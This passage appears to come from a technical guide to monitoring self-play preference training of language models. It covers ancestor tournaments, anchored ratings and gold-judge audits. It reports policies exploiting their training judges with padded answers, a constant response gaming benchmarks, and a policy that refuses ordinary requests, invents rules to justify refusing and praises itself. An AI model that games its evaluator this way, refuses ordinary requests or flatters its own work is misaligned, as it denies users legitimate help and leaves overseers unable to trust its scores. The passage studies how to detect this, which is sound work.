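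These options have a long history in competitive co-evolution, where computer programs or simulated robots, such as predators and prey, evolve by competing with one another. In *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, Cartlidge and Bullock (2004) call plots of relative fitness over time "effectively meaningless" because of the Red Queen effect. The same curve can appear whether the populations are progressing, cycling or drifting at random.

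In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed testing against ancestors with the "Current Individual versus Ancestral Opponent" (CIAO) plot. After a run ends, the best individual of each generation plays the best opponent from its own generation and from every earlier one. The results fill a triangular grid, where the shade of each cell shows the margin of victory. If progress is steady, the shading changes smoothly because older ancestors lose by more. Regular cycling produces diagonal bands because the current individual beats its recent ancestors, loses to somewhat older ones, and beats still older ones.

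Take the earlier circle of three responses, in which 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each two times in three. Suppose the starting policy picks all three equally often, and training then moves the policy to response 2, to response 1, to response 3, and round again. The table gives the win rate of each checkpoint against every earlier one:

| Checkpoint | Start | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
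| A (response 2) | 50% | | | | | |
| B (response 1) | 50% | 67% | | | | |
| C (response 3) | 50% | 33% | 67% | | | |
| D (response 2) | 50% | 50% | 33% | 67% | | |
| E (response 1) | 50% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 67% | |
| F (response 3) | 50% | 33% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 67% |

A monitor who uses only the starting policy sees the first column, where the win rate never changes. A monitor who uses only the previous checkpoint sees a 67% win every time from B onward, which looks like unbroken progress. The diagonal bands in the full grid show that the policy is cycling. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* (Richter, 2018) makes the general point that even if every solution beats the previous generation, the newest may not beat those from two generations back. Here C beats B and B beats A, but C loses to A.

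Cartlidge and Bullock found 22 CIAO plots in the literature, none of which had regular bands. Eight showed progress, four showed no progress, and ten had an irregular patchwork that they call tartan. Their experiments with rock–paper–scissors players showed that a tartan pattern can come from irregular cycling but is also consistent with random drift, so the plot alone cannot establish which occurred.

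They therefore recommend pairing the plot with measures specific to the problem. In one of their runs, they marked each generation in which the best player of one population strongly favored paper, or the best player of the other strongly favored rock. The pattern of marks repeated about every 40 generations. For a language model, one could similarly record average length, refusals, formatting or flattery at each checkpoint. If the grid has bands and the average length rises and falls with them, a cycle is a plausible explanation.

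**Tests against all generations.** Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano extended the idea in 1998 with the *master tournament*, which also tests individuals against opponents from later generations. With separate populations of predators and prey, the later opponents add new information, because early predators against late prey is a different contest from late predators against early prey. In self-play with one policy and an antisymmetric judge, each win rate against a later opponent is 100% minus a win rate already in the triangle above, so the later opponents add no information.

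The tournament can separate *historical progress*, which means doing better against older opponents, from *global progress*, which means doing better against opponents in general, including ones the individual has never met. In *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Luca Simione and Nolfi evolved predator and prey robots for 150,000 generations. With their new algorithm, the two populations' scores against each other stayed fairly stable, but the tournament showed that both had improved. Predators from the last generation scored about 0.25 against the prey of their own time and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. A plain algorithm that ran for just as long produced no evidence of either kind of progress.

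A full tournament takes a lot of compute because the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of checkpoints. Miconi and Channon, in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, sampled roughly every tenth generation of a 500-generation run, which cut the number of contests by a factor of 100. They argue that this loses only short-term detail and makes long-term trends easier to see. But sampling can also miss a short cycle. A monitor who sampled only checkpoints A and D from the table would compare two identical policies and see a 50% win rate. Including a few consecutive checkpoints in the sample guards against this.

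Miconi and Channon also use the grid to find lost abilities. An individual that loses to an opponent its predecessor could beat has lost some ability, perhaps only briefly. For a language model, the monitor can use that cell of the grid to find which two sets of stored answers to read side by side.

**Tests against other runs.** A tournament within one run covers only the opponents that the run produced. Nolfi and Floreano evolved some robots against the latest champion and others against a "Hall of Fame" of all past champions. The Hall of Fame robots became better at beating their own ancestors, but in some circumstances they lost to robots that had evolved without the Hall of Fame. Miconi and Channon therefore recommend matches between individuals from separate runs. In preference training, the opponents could be checkpoints from a run with a different random seed or loss function.

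When Jason Noble and Richard Watson evolved poker players in 2001, they wrote several reference strategies by hand and left them unchanged, according to *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (Casas, 2015). The strategies were not optimal, but they gave the evolving players a fixed point of comparison. Stored answers by people or by an outside model can do the same for a language model, and they need not be excellent either.

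Fixing the opponent only partly solves the problem in preference training. It was enough to make results comparable in the robot experiments because the simulator determined whether the predator touched the prey. In preference training, a model picks the winner, and if that model is the training judge, drift can still look like improvement, as it did with the 95.3% reading in the G/B example.

### SPPO, DPO and IPO against GPT-4 Turbo

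The SPPO experiments include a real example of this split. Besides using SPPO and IPO, Wu and colleagues trained the same Mistral model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which widens the gap between the probabilities of the winning and losing answers. The DPO training also ran for three rounds with PairRM as the judge.

Wu and colleagues then had PairRM compare the models from all three methods with one another and with the starting model, in effect a master tournament across three runs. Newer models beat older ones under DPO, as they had under SPPO and IPO. SPPO and IPO beat DPO in every round. SPPO led IPO for two rounds, but IPO overtook it in the third. A monitor who relied on these comparisons would have chosen the final IPO model.

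The next table shows the same models' scores on two outside tests. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as both opponent and judge. The length correction offsets the judge's tendency to favor longer answers. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math problems with known answers.

| Model | Length-corrected win rate | Raw win rate | Average length, characters | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
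| Starting model | 17.11% | 14.72% | 1,676 | 41.93 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.81% | 20.44% | 1,723 | 40.33 |
| DPO, round 2 | 24.23% | 24.46% | 2,028 | 39.95 |
| DPO, round 3 | 22.30% | 23.39% | 2,189 | 32.30 |
| IPO, round 1 | 23.78% | 20.77% | 1,693 | 43.75 |
| IPO, round 2 | 21.08% | 23.38% | 2,660 | 39.20 |
| IPO, round 3 | 20.06% | 22.47% | 2,760 | 37.45 |
| SPPO, round 1 | 24.79% | 23.51% | 1,855 | 43.82 |
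| SPPO, round 2 | 26.89% | 27.62% | 2,019 | 44.35 |
| SPPO, round 3 | 28.53% | 31.02% | 2,163 | 42.68 |

(Wu and colleagues also mention a best IPO win rate of 25.45% in their text, which matches none of the IPO rows in their own table.)

IPO's performance on AlpacaEval peaked after one round. It lost more than half of that gain over the next two rounds, although PairRM scored both as improvements. The final IPO model still beat GPT-4 Turbo more often than the starting model did, but it scored 4.5 points below the starting model on GSM8K.

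SPPO improved on AlpacaEval in every round and ended slightly above the starting model on GSM8K. SPPO also raised the length-corrected win rate of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 22.9% to 38.8%. Self-play against an imperfect judge therefore does not always cause visible drift within three rounds. But the Mistral model's score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that GPT-4 scores directly, fell from 7.51 to 7.21 after the first round of SPPO before reaching 7.59 after the third. Wu and colleagues say they are not certain why.

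Some of the smaller movements may be noise. With 805 prompts, a win rate near 20% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. IPO's fall of 3.7 points between rounds 1 and 3 is a little under two standard errors of the difference if the readings are independent, though the true standard error is probably somewhat smaller because both rounds used the same prompts. The 8.5-point gap between the final SPPO and IPO models, which PairRM ranked in the opposite order, is about four standard errors and so is less likely to be noise.

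Without the length correction, IPO appears to improve, with its win rate rising from 20.8% in round 1 to 22.5% in round 3. A monitor could have used a fixed opponent and a different judge and still missed the decline in the corrected win rate, because the new judge, GPT-4 Turbo, also tends to favor long answers.

The opponent, the judge and the prompts all changed together in this comparison, so it does not isolate the effect of the frozen opponent. GPT-4 Turbo also judged the models' answers against its own. Two further measurements would help separate the causes. GPT-4 Turbo could compare the final IPO model with the first-round one, which would change the judge but keep an opponent from the same run. PairRM could compare each IPO model with GPT-4 Turbo's stored answers, which would change the opponent but keep the judge.

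PairRM's bias toward long answers may not explain all of the damage. Wu and colleagues suggest that scores on GSM8K and similar tests fell because of an "alignment tax", a loss of general ability that can accompany training on preferences. The DPO results also suggest that something besides length contributed. The final DPO model's answers were almost as short as SPPO's, but its GSM8K score fell 9.6 points, about twice as much as IPO's. The company Snorkel had also trained the same Mistral model with DPO and PairRM. The resulting model's answers averaged 2,736 characters, nearly as long as IPO's, but it still reached a length-corrected win rate of 26.4%.

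So the fall in GSM8K scores is evidence of harm, but not by itself evidence that the policy was exploiting its judge, because a model can also lose arithmetic skill when its training never rewards arithmetic. Three findings together make exploitation likely for IPO: its answers became 63% longer between rounds 1 and 3, its standing with PairRM rose, and its length-corrected standing with GPT-4 Turbo fell.

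### When the opponent becomes too weak

A frozen opponent stops being a useful comparison once the policy beats it almost every time, which is called *saturation*. Nash-MD policies have scored close to 98% against their starting model. Co-evolution researchers call a similar problem *disengagement*, which Cartlidge and Bullock describe as one population outperforming the other by so much that selection can no longer distinguish between opponents.

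The Bradley–Terry model shows how fast the information disappears. If d is the difference between the policy's score and the opponent's, the win rate is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

and a small gain in d raises p by about p(1 − p) times that gain. The factor is 0.25 when the win rate is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. The next table follows the same improvement, a gain of 0.2 in d, from three starting points. The last column gives the comparisons needed at each of the two checkpoints to detect the gain, using separate prompts and the same 5% false-alarm risk and 80% power as before.

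| Win rate before | Win rate after | Comparisons per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | about 1,600 |
| 95% | 95.9% | about 9,000 |
| 99% | 99.2% | about 44,000 |

Saturation hides losses in the same way. Suppose most of the opponent's answers are wrong, and the policy's are correct but increasingly padded. A careful reader would still choose the policy's answer nearly every time, so the win rate would stay near its ceiling as the padding grew.

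The monitor should therefore add a stronger opponent before the win rate against the old one saturates, and run both for a while. A win rate of about 80% is a sensible point to start. The judge can compare stored answers from earlier checkpoints with the new opponent's answers, so the policy doesn't have to generate new ones. Suppose the last four checkpoints score 78%, 84%, 88% and 91% against the old opponent, and 31%, 38%, 44% and 49% against the new one. Both sets of win rates rank the checkpoints in the same order, so the new opponent can replace the old one.

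If the new readings were 31%, 38%, 35% and 29%, the policy would be doing better against one opponent and worse against the other. That could point to a blind spot or a cycle, or the opponents might just have different strengths. The monitor should read the answers before choosing which line to trust.

The two lines should stay separate on the plot. The drop from 91% to 49% at the last checkpoint reflects the change of opponent, and adding 42 points to every later win rate to join them would soon produce values above 100%. Putting the results on a common scale requires scores fitted to results against many opponents.

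A recent checkpoint is a convenient but risky replacement because it may already have drifted. In the G/B example, the policy at step 30 wins only 4.7% of its comparisons with the starting policy under the true preference. Against the step-20 checkpoint, it would win 39%, so the loss would look much smaller, because that checkpoint already gives bad answers 74% of the time. An outside model avoids this problem. Whichever replacement the monitor picks, it can still measure the total change by occasionally comparing the policy with the original opponent.

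### When the frozen opponent becomes part of training

A frozen opponent is also less useful if the policy trains against it, because the policy can learn what beats those particular answers. Its win rate is then a weaker measure of how it performs against other opponents. One possible explanation for the failure of the Hall of Fame robots is that their strategies fitted the archive too closely.

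Simione and Nolfi designed their algorithm to prevent this. They picked 10 opponents from a population of 80 for each phase of training, then ranked the newly evolved robots and the existing ones by their results against all 80, and kept the best. Robots that had improved against the 10 training opponents but did worse against the rest tended to drop out. In the plain version, robots trained against all 80 at once, so no opponents remained for a separate check.

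A monitor with an archive can use the same split, but a clean measurement requires keeping some opponents out of training entirely. In the robot experiments, an opponent that served as a check in one phase could become a training opponent in the next, which is acceptable for guiding evolution. Nash-MD's training opponent is a mixture that includes the starting policy, so an outside model is the better frozen opponent for a Nash-MD run.

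The overlap can be less obvious when a stronger model helps with training. In the main runs by Tsai and colleagues, GPT-4o wrote example answers for the training set and rated the candidates. It also wrote the opposing answers for the final test and judged the results. The test prompts came from a separate benchmark, so the policy had not trained on the exact answers it faced, but it had learned from GPT-4o's answers and ratings. The comparison with GPT-4-0613 used that model's answers instead, but GPT-4o still judged the results.

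Freezing the opponent does not protect the judge from manipulation either. The fixed text that scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 was competing against frozen answers. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), which reported that result, also found that a constant response scored 9.55 on MT-Bench, where the final SPPO model had scored 7.59.

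## Rating checkpoints on a scale with a fixed zero

A rating puts results against many opponents on one scale, so it can still be used after a monitor swaps out a frozen opponent. Each policy gets a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how often one policy beats the other. Comparisons determine only these differences, so the scale has no zero of its own. An *anchored rating* sets the zero by holding a frozen opponent's score at a set value.

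### From win rates to scores

The Bradley–Terry formula from the previous section extends to a whole pool of policies. If policy i has the score θ_i, it predicts

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

The difference θ_i − θ_j is the log-odds that policy i beats policy j. If policy i wins 60% of their comparisons, its score is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With more than two policies, there may be no set of scores that matches every win rate exactly, so the software chooses the scores that make the observed results most probable.

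Elo ratings, which come from chess, use the same curve but are measured in points. One unit of log-odds is 400/ln 10 points, or about 174. A lead of 100 points predicts a 64% win rate, 200 points predict 76%, and 400 points predict 91%. Elo scales also add a constant to every rating. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) adds 1,500. Arena, a company whose public leaderboard ranks chatbots by visitors' votes, usually adds 1,000 and calls the conversion "purely cosmetic".

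The constant makes no difference to the predictions, because it cancels:

(θ_i + c) − (θ_j + c) = θ_i − θ_j

Three checkpoints with scores of 0, 100 and 250 would therefore produce the same results as three with scores of 1,000, 1,100 and 1,250. Comparing checkpoints from one run can show how far apart their scores are, but the scores have no absolute level until the monitor fixes one of them.

Comparing a policy with itself does not even provide a difference in scores. The rating model predicts a win probability of 1/2 whatever the policy's score is, so the result has no effect on the fit. Arena filters these matches out of its data, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). They are rare there, but in pure self-play every training comparison is a match of a policy against itself.

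Chess federations update ratings after each event, but this doesn't fix the overall level of the ratings either. A player's new rating is the old one plus K times the difference between the actual and expected score, where K sets the size of the adjustment. In an example from Richter, five players start at 1,600 with K = 15, and each plays the other four. The ratings predict two wins for each player. The player who wins all four games rises to 1,630, the one who loses all four falls to 1,570, and the other three win two each and stay at 1,600. The gains and losses cancel, so the average remains 1,600, and it would remain there even if all five players became worse.

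Some software sets the level by fixing an average. *RankJudge* (2026), which describes a benchmark for judge models, rescales the fitted strengths so that their mean is one. That works for a single table, but a pool of checkpoints keeps growing, and each addition can shift the existing scores. If the average must be zero and the second checkpoint is 100 points above the first, the two get −50 and +50. Adding a third checkpoint 100 points above the second changes the scores to −100, 0 and +100, so the first checkpoint loses 50 points even though it hasn't changed.

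A penalty on large scores can also hide the lack of a fixed zero. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* adds a small penalty of this kind to its fit. The software then returns a single answer, but only because the penalty centers the scores on zero, so getting a single answer does not mean that the scale has an anchor.

### Fitting an anchored rating

The monitor can build the rating from the same stored answers as the frozen-opponent test:

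1. Choose one frozen opponent as the anchor and set its score to 0.
2. Compare every checkpoint directly with the anchor, as in that test.
3. Once checkpoints beat the anchor almost every time, also compare them with several archived opponents, each of which has its own direct comparisons with the anchor.
4. After adding a checkpoint, fit all the scores again from all the comparisons.
5. Report each checkpoint's difference from the anchor, with a 95% interval.

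The archived opponents in step 3 matter because a policy that wins every comparison has no finite Bradley–Terry score. They also keep the pool connected. If the first five checkpoints have played only one another, and so have the next five, adding a constant to all the scores in one group doesn't change the fit, so the results can't determine which group is higher. A program that penalizes large scores would still center both groups on zero, and a plot would show them as if they shared a scale.

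The monitor should keep the results of checkpoints that no longer appear on the plot. Arena does this with retired models, because their past comparisons still help estimate the scores of the models they played.

Unlike the chess-style update, refitting everything, as in step 4, gives a result that doesn't depend on the order of the games. Arena replaced that update with a joint Bradley–Terry fit because it has the full history of comparisons and most of the models don't change. Both are also true of stored checkpoints. The refit may shift old scores slightly as new results come in, so the monitor should redraw the whole curve each time instead of just adding a point.

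For a checkpoint with n direct comparisons and a win rate of p, the standard error of the log-odds is

1/√(n · p · (1 − p))

A checkpoint that wins 60% of 500 comparisons against the anchor is 70 points above it, with a 95% interval of about 31 points either way. In larger fits, the interval should be based on the uncertainty of the difference between the checkpoint and the anchor. If it is instead based on the checkpoint's distance from the pool average, subtracting the anchor's score afterward shifts the interval but doesn't correct its width. If the anchor has played few comparisons, the intervals for all the checkpoints will be wide.

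The bootstrap can produce such intervals by repeating the fit on many random resamples of the data. When every checkpoint answers the same prompts, it should resample whole prompts rather than individual comparisons, because one difficult prompt can affect many comparisons. Arena used the bootstrap until July 2025, when it switched to a formula that gave nearly the same intervals with much less computation. Arena, then called LMArena, also released its ranking code, Arena-Rank.

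### Anchors in public rankings

Public rankings differ in what they hold fixed. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) set the first model's coefficient to zero in *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced Arena's leaderboard. When LMArena later studied how scores changed over time, in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, it held the score of the open model Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct at 1,114 in every recalculation.

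The evaluation company Artificial Analysis rates models by having a panel of judges compare their output on 220 work tasks. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the anchor as DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, set at 1,600. Claude Opus 5.5 led the company's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* with 1,866. On the usual Elo scale, that score predicts that the panel would prefer Claude's output to the anchor's about 82% of the time.

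*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) anchors its rating scale for game-playing language-model agents in two ways. Within a single table, it gives the weakest model a score of zero. When new models join later, it holds fixed the average score of a set of unchanged baseline models, so the new models cannot shift the scale. The second method suits a long training run because it doesn't depend on one opponent's results. The baselines must be frozen, because an average over recent checkpoints would move with the policy.

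Fixing the anchor's score does not keep the voting conditions the same. LMArena's study compared votes from before and after a website redesign that let users continue a conversation with a new pair of models after voting. Including votes from these later turns lowered the scores of all the Gemini models. A similar change affecting the anchor would not appear in its own score. If voters began to dislike Mixtral's style, Mixtral would stay at 1,114 and the other models would rise. The frozen-opponent test rules out most of these shifts because its setup is fixed.

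### The cost of a chain

Building a rating by adding up thirty small gains from the lagged win rates that a run already produces can go wrong. The G/B example, in which the share of blind-spot answers rises from 5% to 95.5% over thirty steps, shows how.

If two checkpoints' shares of B responses differ by d, the judge prefers the later checkpoint with probability (1 + d)/2. The log-odds are

log((1 + d)/(1 − d))

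For small d, the formula gives about 2d log-odds. The thirty gains in the share add up to 0.905, so the thirty links add up to about 1.81 log-odds, or 315 Elo points, which predicts a win rate of 86% against the starting policy. A single direct comparison with d = 0.905 gives 3.00 log-odds, or 521 points, and a win rate of 95.3%. The formula rises faster than d, so splitting one large move into small links makes the total too low.

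The next table gives the step-30 policy's score under the training judge, with the starting policy at zero. Each pair of checkpoints has 500 comparisons, and a coin flip settles ties. The scores are what each method would give without sampling noise, and the standard errors show how much noise to expect.

| Pairs compared | Total comparisons | Score at step 30 | Standard error | Predicted win rate against start |
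|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty lagged links | 15,000 | +315 | 85 | 86% |
| Three links of ten steps | 1,500 | +330 | 29 | 87% |
| All six pairs among steps 0, 10, 20 and 30 | 3,000 | +404 | 15 | 91% |
| Step 30 against the start | 500 | +521 | 37 | 95.3% |

The full chain has a standard error of 0.49 log-odds, because the errors of thirty links accumulate. The direct comparison has a standard error of 0.21 with one-thirtieth of the verdicts. Longer links reduce the noise but leave most of the shortfall. More comparisons would not reduce the shortfall, since the scores in the table are already calculated as if every win rate were measured perfectly.

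The four methods disagree because the judge's win rates in this example do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. If they followed it exactly, the methods would agree apart from noise. The six-pair fit has the smallest standard error, but its score is 117 points too low to predict the result against the starting policy. An interval of 30 points on either side of that score would exclude the right value.

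Chiang and colleagues use "sandwich" standard errors, which stay valid in large samples even when the statistical model is wrong. But these errors measure the uncertainty in the best-fitting score, which can still predict the result for a particular pair badly. The best-fitting score also depends on which pairs the judge compared and how often, so they weight the data to count each pair equally, however often visitors voted on it.

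A monitoring plot should show each checkpoint's direct win rate against the starting policy next to its rating. If the two disagree by more than their errors can explain, the direct win rate is the better measure of how the judge compares that checkpoint with the starting policy.

### When one score cannot fit the results

Cyclic preferences cause a worse problem, because a single score can hide them completely. In the earlier loop of three responses, each response beats the next in two out of three comparisons. A Bradley–Terry fit with equal numbers of comparisons gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Richter's three middle players also form a loop, which is why their ratings stayed at 1,600.

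The equilibrium policy, which picks each of the three equally often, gets the same score because it wins half its comparisons with each of them. The rating therefore cannot distinguish the policy that self-play training aims for from three policies that each usually lose to one of the others.

A rating can also fail when the preferences contain no cycle. Munos and colleagues cite work by Bertrand and others (2023) in which Elo scores put such policies in the wrong order. The G/B example is milder, since its scores put the checkpoints in the right order but predict the wrong win rates.

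A monitor can check for these problems in three ways.

A residual is the observed win rate minus the predicted one. In the loop of three responses, every residual is about 17 points, or more than seven standard errors with 500 comparisons per pair. In the six-pair G/B fit, the observed win rate against the start is 61.5% for step 10 and 95.3% for step 30, while the predicted rates are 65.0% and 91.1%. The fit overstates the improvement at step 10 and understates it at step 30, as the chain did for short and long moves.

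The monitor can hold one pair out of the fit and check how well the scores predict it. This is a stricter test than the residual because the held-out result has not influenced the scores. Without the comparison between step 30 and the start, the other five G/B pairs predict a win rate of 89.0% for that comparison. The actual rate is 95.3%, and with 500 comparisons per pair, the difference is too large to be chance.

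The monitor can count loops, which are triples of checkpoints in which each member beats one of the others and loses to the other. N checkpoints form N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 triples. If three checkpoints are equally good and the results are effectively coin flips, they form a loop one time in four, so ten equal checkpoints would have about 30 loops among their 120 triples by chance. Neighboring checkpoints in self-play are often nearly equal, so a raw count would be misleading. With 500 comparisons per pair, a sensible rule is to count only loops in which all three winners score above about 54.4%, the point where a result differs from one half at the usual 5% significance level.

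The G/B run fails the first two tests. It passes the third because every checkpoint beats all earlier ones under the training judge, so a rating is still a fair summary of their order. If there are clear loops in the third test, even the order means little.

In that case the monitor should report the full table of win rates between checkpoints, which requires no assumption about scores. If only one number per checkpoint can be plotted, the checkpoint's lowest win rate against the others is a reasonable choice. In the loop example, that number is 50% for the equilibrium policy and 33% for the other three. However, it depends on which opponents are in the table, and it will tend to be too low by chance when there are few comparisons per pair.

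### The same scale under another judge

The anchor fixes the zero but does not change the judge. In the G/B example, with the starting policy at zero, the final checkpoint's rating is about +520 under the training judge and about −520 under the true preference. Both ratings use the same prompts and stored answers, so the difference comes entirely from the verdicts.

A monitor with two sources of verdicts should therefore fit a separate scale for each. Suppose a team collects 500 verdicts on these two policies from the training judge and 500 from careful readers, then fits one scale to all 1,000. The combined win rate would be about 50%, and the final checkpoint would get a rating near zero, as though training had changed nothing.

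## Auditing against known answers or a gold judge

Frozen opponents and anchored ratings still depend on a judge, so its blind spots affect the scores. An audit adds a second source of verdicts that the monitor treats as correct. This *gold judge* can be an answer key, a set of unit tests or a stronger reward model. It does not train the policy, and the training judge has no access to its verdicts on the audited answers. If the training judge's score keeps rising while the gold score stays flat or falls, the policy is raising its score without getting better at the task.

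With an answer key, the audit has four steps:

1. Set aside prompts with known answers, and keep them out of training.
2. At each checkpoint, starting with the untrained policy, have the policy answer these prompts afresh.
3. Score every answer with the training judge, which does not see the key, and then with the key.
4. Plot both scores and the difference between them.

The answers in step 2 have to be new. A fixed judge makes the same mistakes on stored answers every time, so its accuracy on an old test set stays constant however far the policy drifts.

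### Gold reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for many later audits. Collecting enough human verdicts would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. Each small model served as the training judge, or *proxy*, for a policy, and the gold model scored the policy's answers.

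They optimized against the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy generates n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest, so the policy doesn't change. The other method, reinforcement learning (RL), adjusts the policy to raise the proxy score. Under both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

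- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization lowers it. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for RL. It returns to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for RL. The proxy score grows roughly in proportion to d, so the proxy and gold curves separate well before the gold score starts to fall.

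Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The RL formula is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite. A penalty on distance from the starting policy did not improve the gold score at a given distance. It acted like stopping early, as in the G/B example, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

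They also warned that the gold model's scores are not the same as human intent. Reward models tend to share errors, so a gold model may miss some of the proxy's faults. They thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a judge, so they advised caution in extrapolating the curves to stronger policies.

### Later gold-judge audits

The same rise and fall has appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the RL formula to methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4 win rates as the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fit about as well, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

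Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how the highest gold gain depends on the amount of preference data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold gain followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. If the gain were simply proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well. The study selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy.

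Retraining the proxy also helps. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds, each time using the gold model to label the latest policy's answers and training a new proxy on them. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank but did not disappear, and for most methods the gains faded after three rounds. Keeping the comparisons from all earlier rounds worked best.

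The gold score does not always fall. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, averaged two gold reward models from different families and measured the share of the proxy's gain that the gold score did not support:

unsupported share = 1 − (gain in gold score)/(gain in proxy score)

After 600 steps of RL, this share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the policy and the proxy. In one run the gold score peaked at step 370 and then stayed level, while the unsupported share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at the end. Someone watching only for a drop in the gold score would have missed this rise.

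Wang and colleagues credit the plateau to their penalty on distance from the starting policy. That may not hold generally, since Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that such a penalty did not prevent the gold score from falling.

Their experiments also show how a gold judge can fail. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and smaller Qwen3 judges were trained on its verdicts. When those judges gave scores without reasoning first, the pattern from 2022 appeared again, with most policies reaching the training judge's top mark of 9 while their gold scores fell. Using larger training judges only delayed the fall.

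Liu and colleagues then trained judges to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning before giving a score. This time the gold score rose too, even though the answers were bad. In the 100 examples they inspected, the policy they examined most closely consistently refused ordinary requests, invented a rule to justify the refusal and praised its own response. The gold judge still gave high marks after Liu and colleagues rewrote its instructions to warn about this pattern. The same policy, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored about 90% on the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge.

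When the training judges learned to reason without copying the gold judge's reasoning, the exploitation was visible in the gold score again. Imitation had probably given the training judge the same weaknesses as the gold judge, so a policy that learned to exploit one could exploit both. A gold judge needs to be independent of the training judge as well as stronger, and someone still has to read the answers.

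In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded each answer by its win rate against the policy's other answers to the same prompt. This keeps the average reward constant, so they tracked progress by comparing the policy with GPT-4o. The policy trained with a reasoning judge again gave manipulative answers, and it did very well on this test and on Arena-Hard-V2 despite the frozen opponent and separate judge.

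### A hidden answer key

An answer key is much harder to manipulate. Chenyu Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* uses one to audit self-play on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. In the main runs, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The same model then judged each answer without seeing the key, and DPO made accepted answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. This process ran for two rounds. The audit compared the policy's final answer with the key, and the results were never used in training.

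Zhou kept the policy's accuracy low on purpose by turning off its reasoning and asking for short, structured answers. That left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. The results cover all 1,319 test questions, and the figures after training are averages over three random seeds:

| | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 0.716 | 0.938 |
| True accuracy | 0.209 | 0.202 |
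| Gap | 0.507 | 0.735 |

(The rounded rates in the last column differ by 0.736, but Zhou reports 0.735.)

Accuracy fell by 0.007, less than the standard error of a single measurement on 1,319 questions, which is about 0.011. The policy therefore solved about as many problems as before, but the judge accepted its wrong answers more often. A longer run of five rounds, audited on 128 questions, showed the same pattern.

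The audit should start with the untrained policy because more than two-thirds of the final gap existed before training began. Self-play added about 23 points to an untrained gap of 51. With separate prompts at each checkpoint and the same 5% false-alarm risk and 80% power as before, detecting an increase this large would take about 70 audited answers before training and 70 after. Detecting a small change in accuracy, such as a fall from 20% to 15%, would take about 900 answers at each checkpoint.

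### Where the gap comes from

Let a be the policy's accuracy. The judge's *false-positive rate* (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and its *false-negative rate* (FNR) is the share of correct answers that it rejects. The judge passes most of the correct answers and some of the wrong ones:

pass rate = a · (1 − FNR) + (1 − a) · FPR

Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap:

gap = (1 − a) · FPR − a · FNR

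Before self-play, the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of correct ones, so

gap = 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507

This matches the measured gap. For one of the trained policies, Zhou reports an FPR of 0.906, and the FNR works out to 0.035. With the average accuracy of 0.202, the formula gives

gap = 0.798 × 0.906 − 0.202 × 0.035 = 0.716

The reported average pass rate of 0.735 is higher because these error rates come from the seed with the mildest effect. If the average false negative rate was the same as that seed's, the average false positive rate must have been about 0.93.

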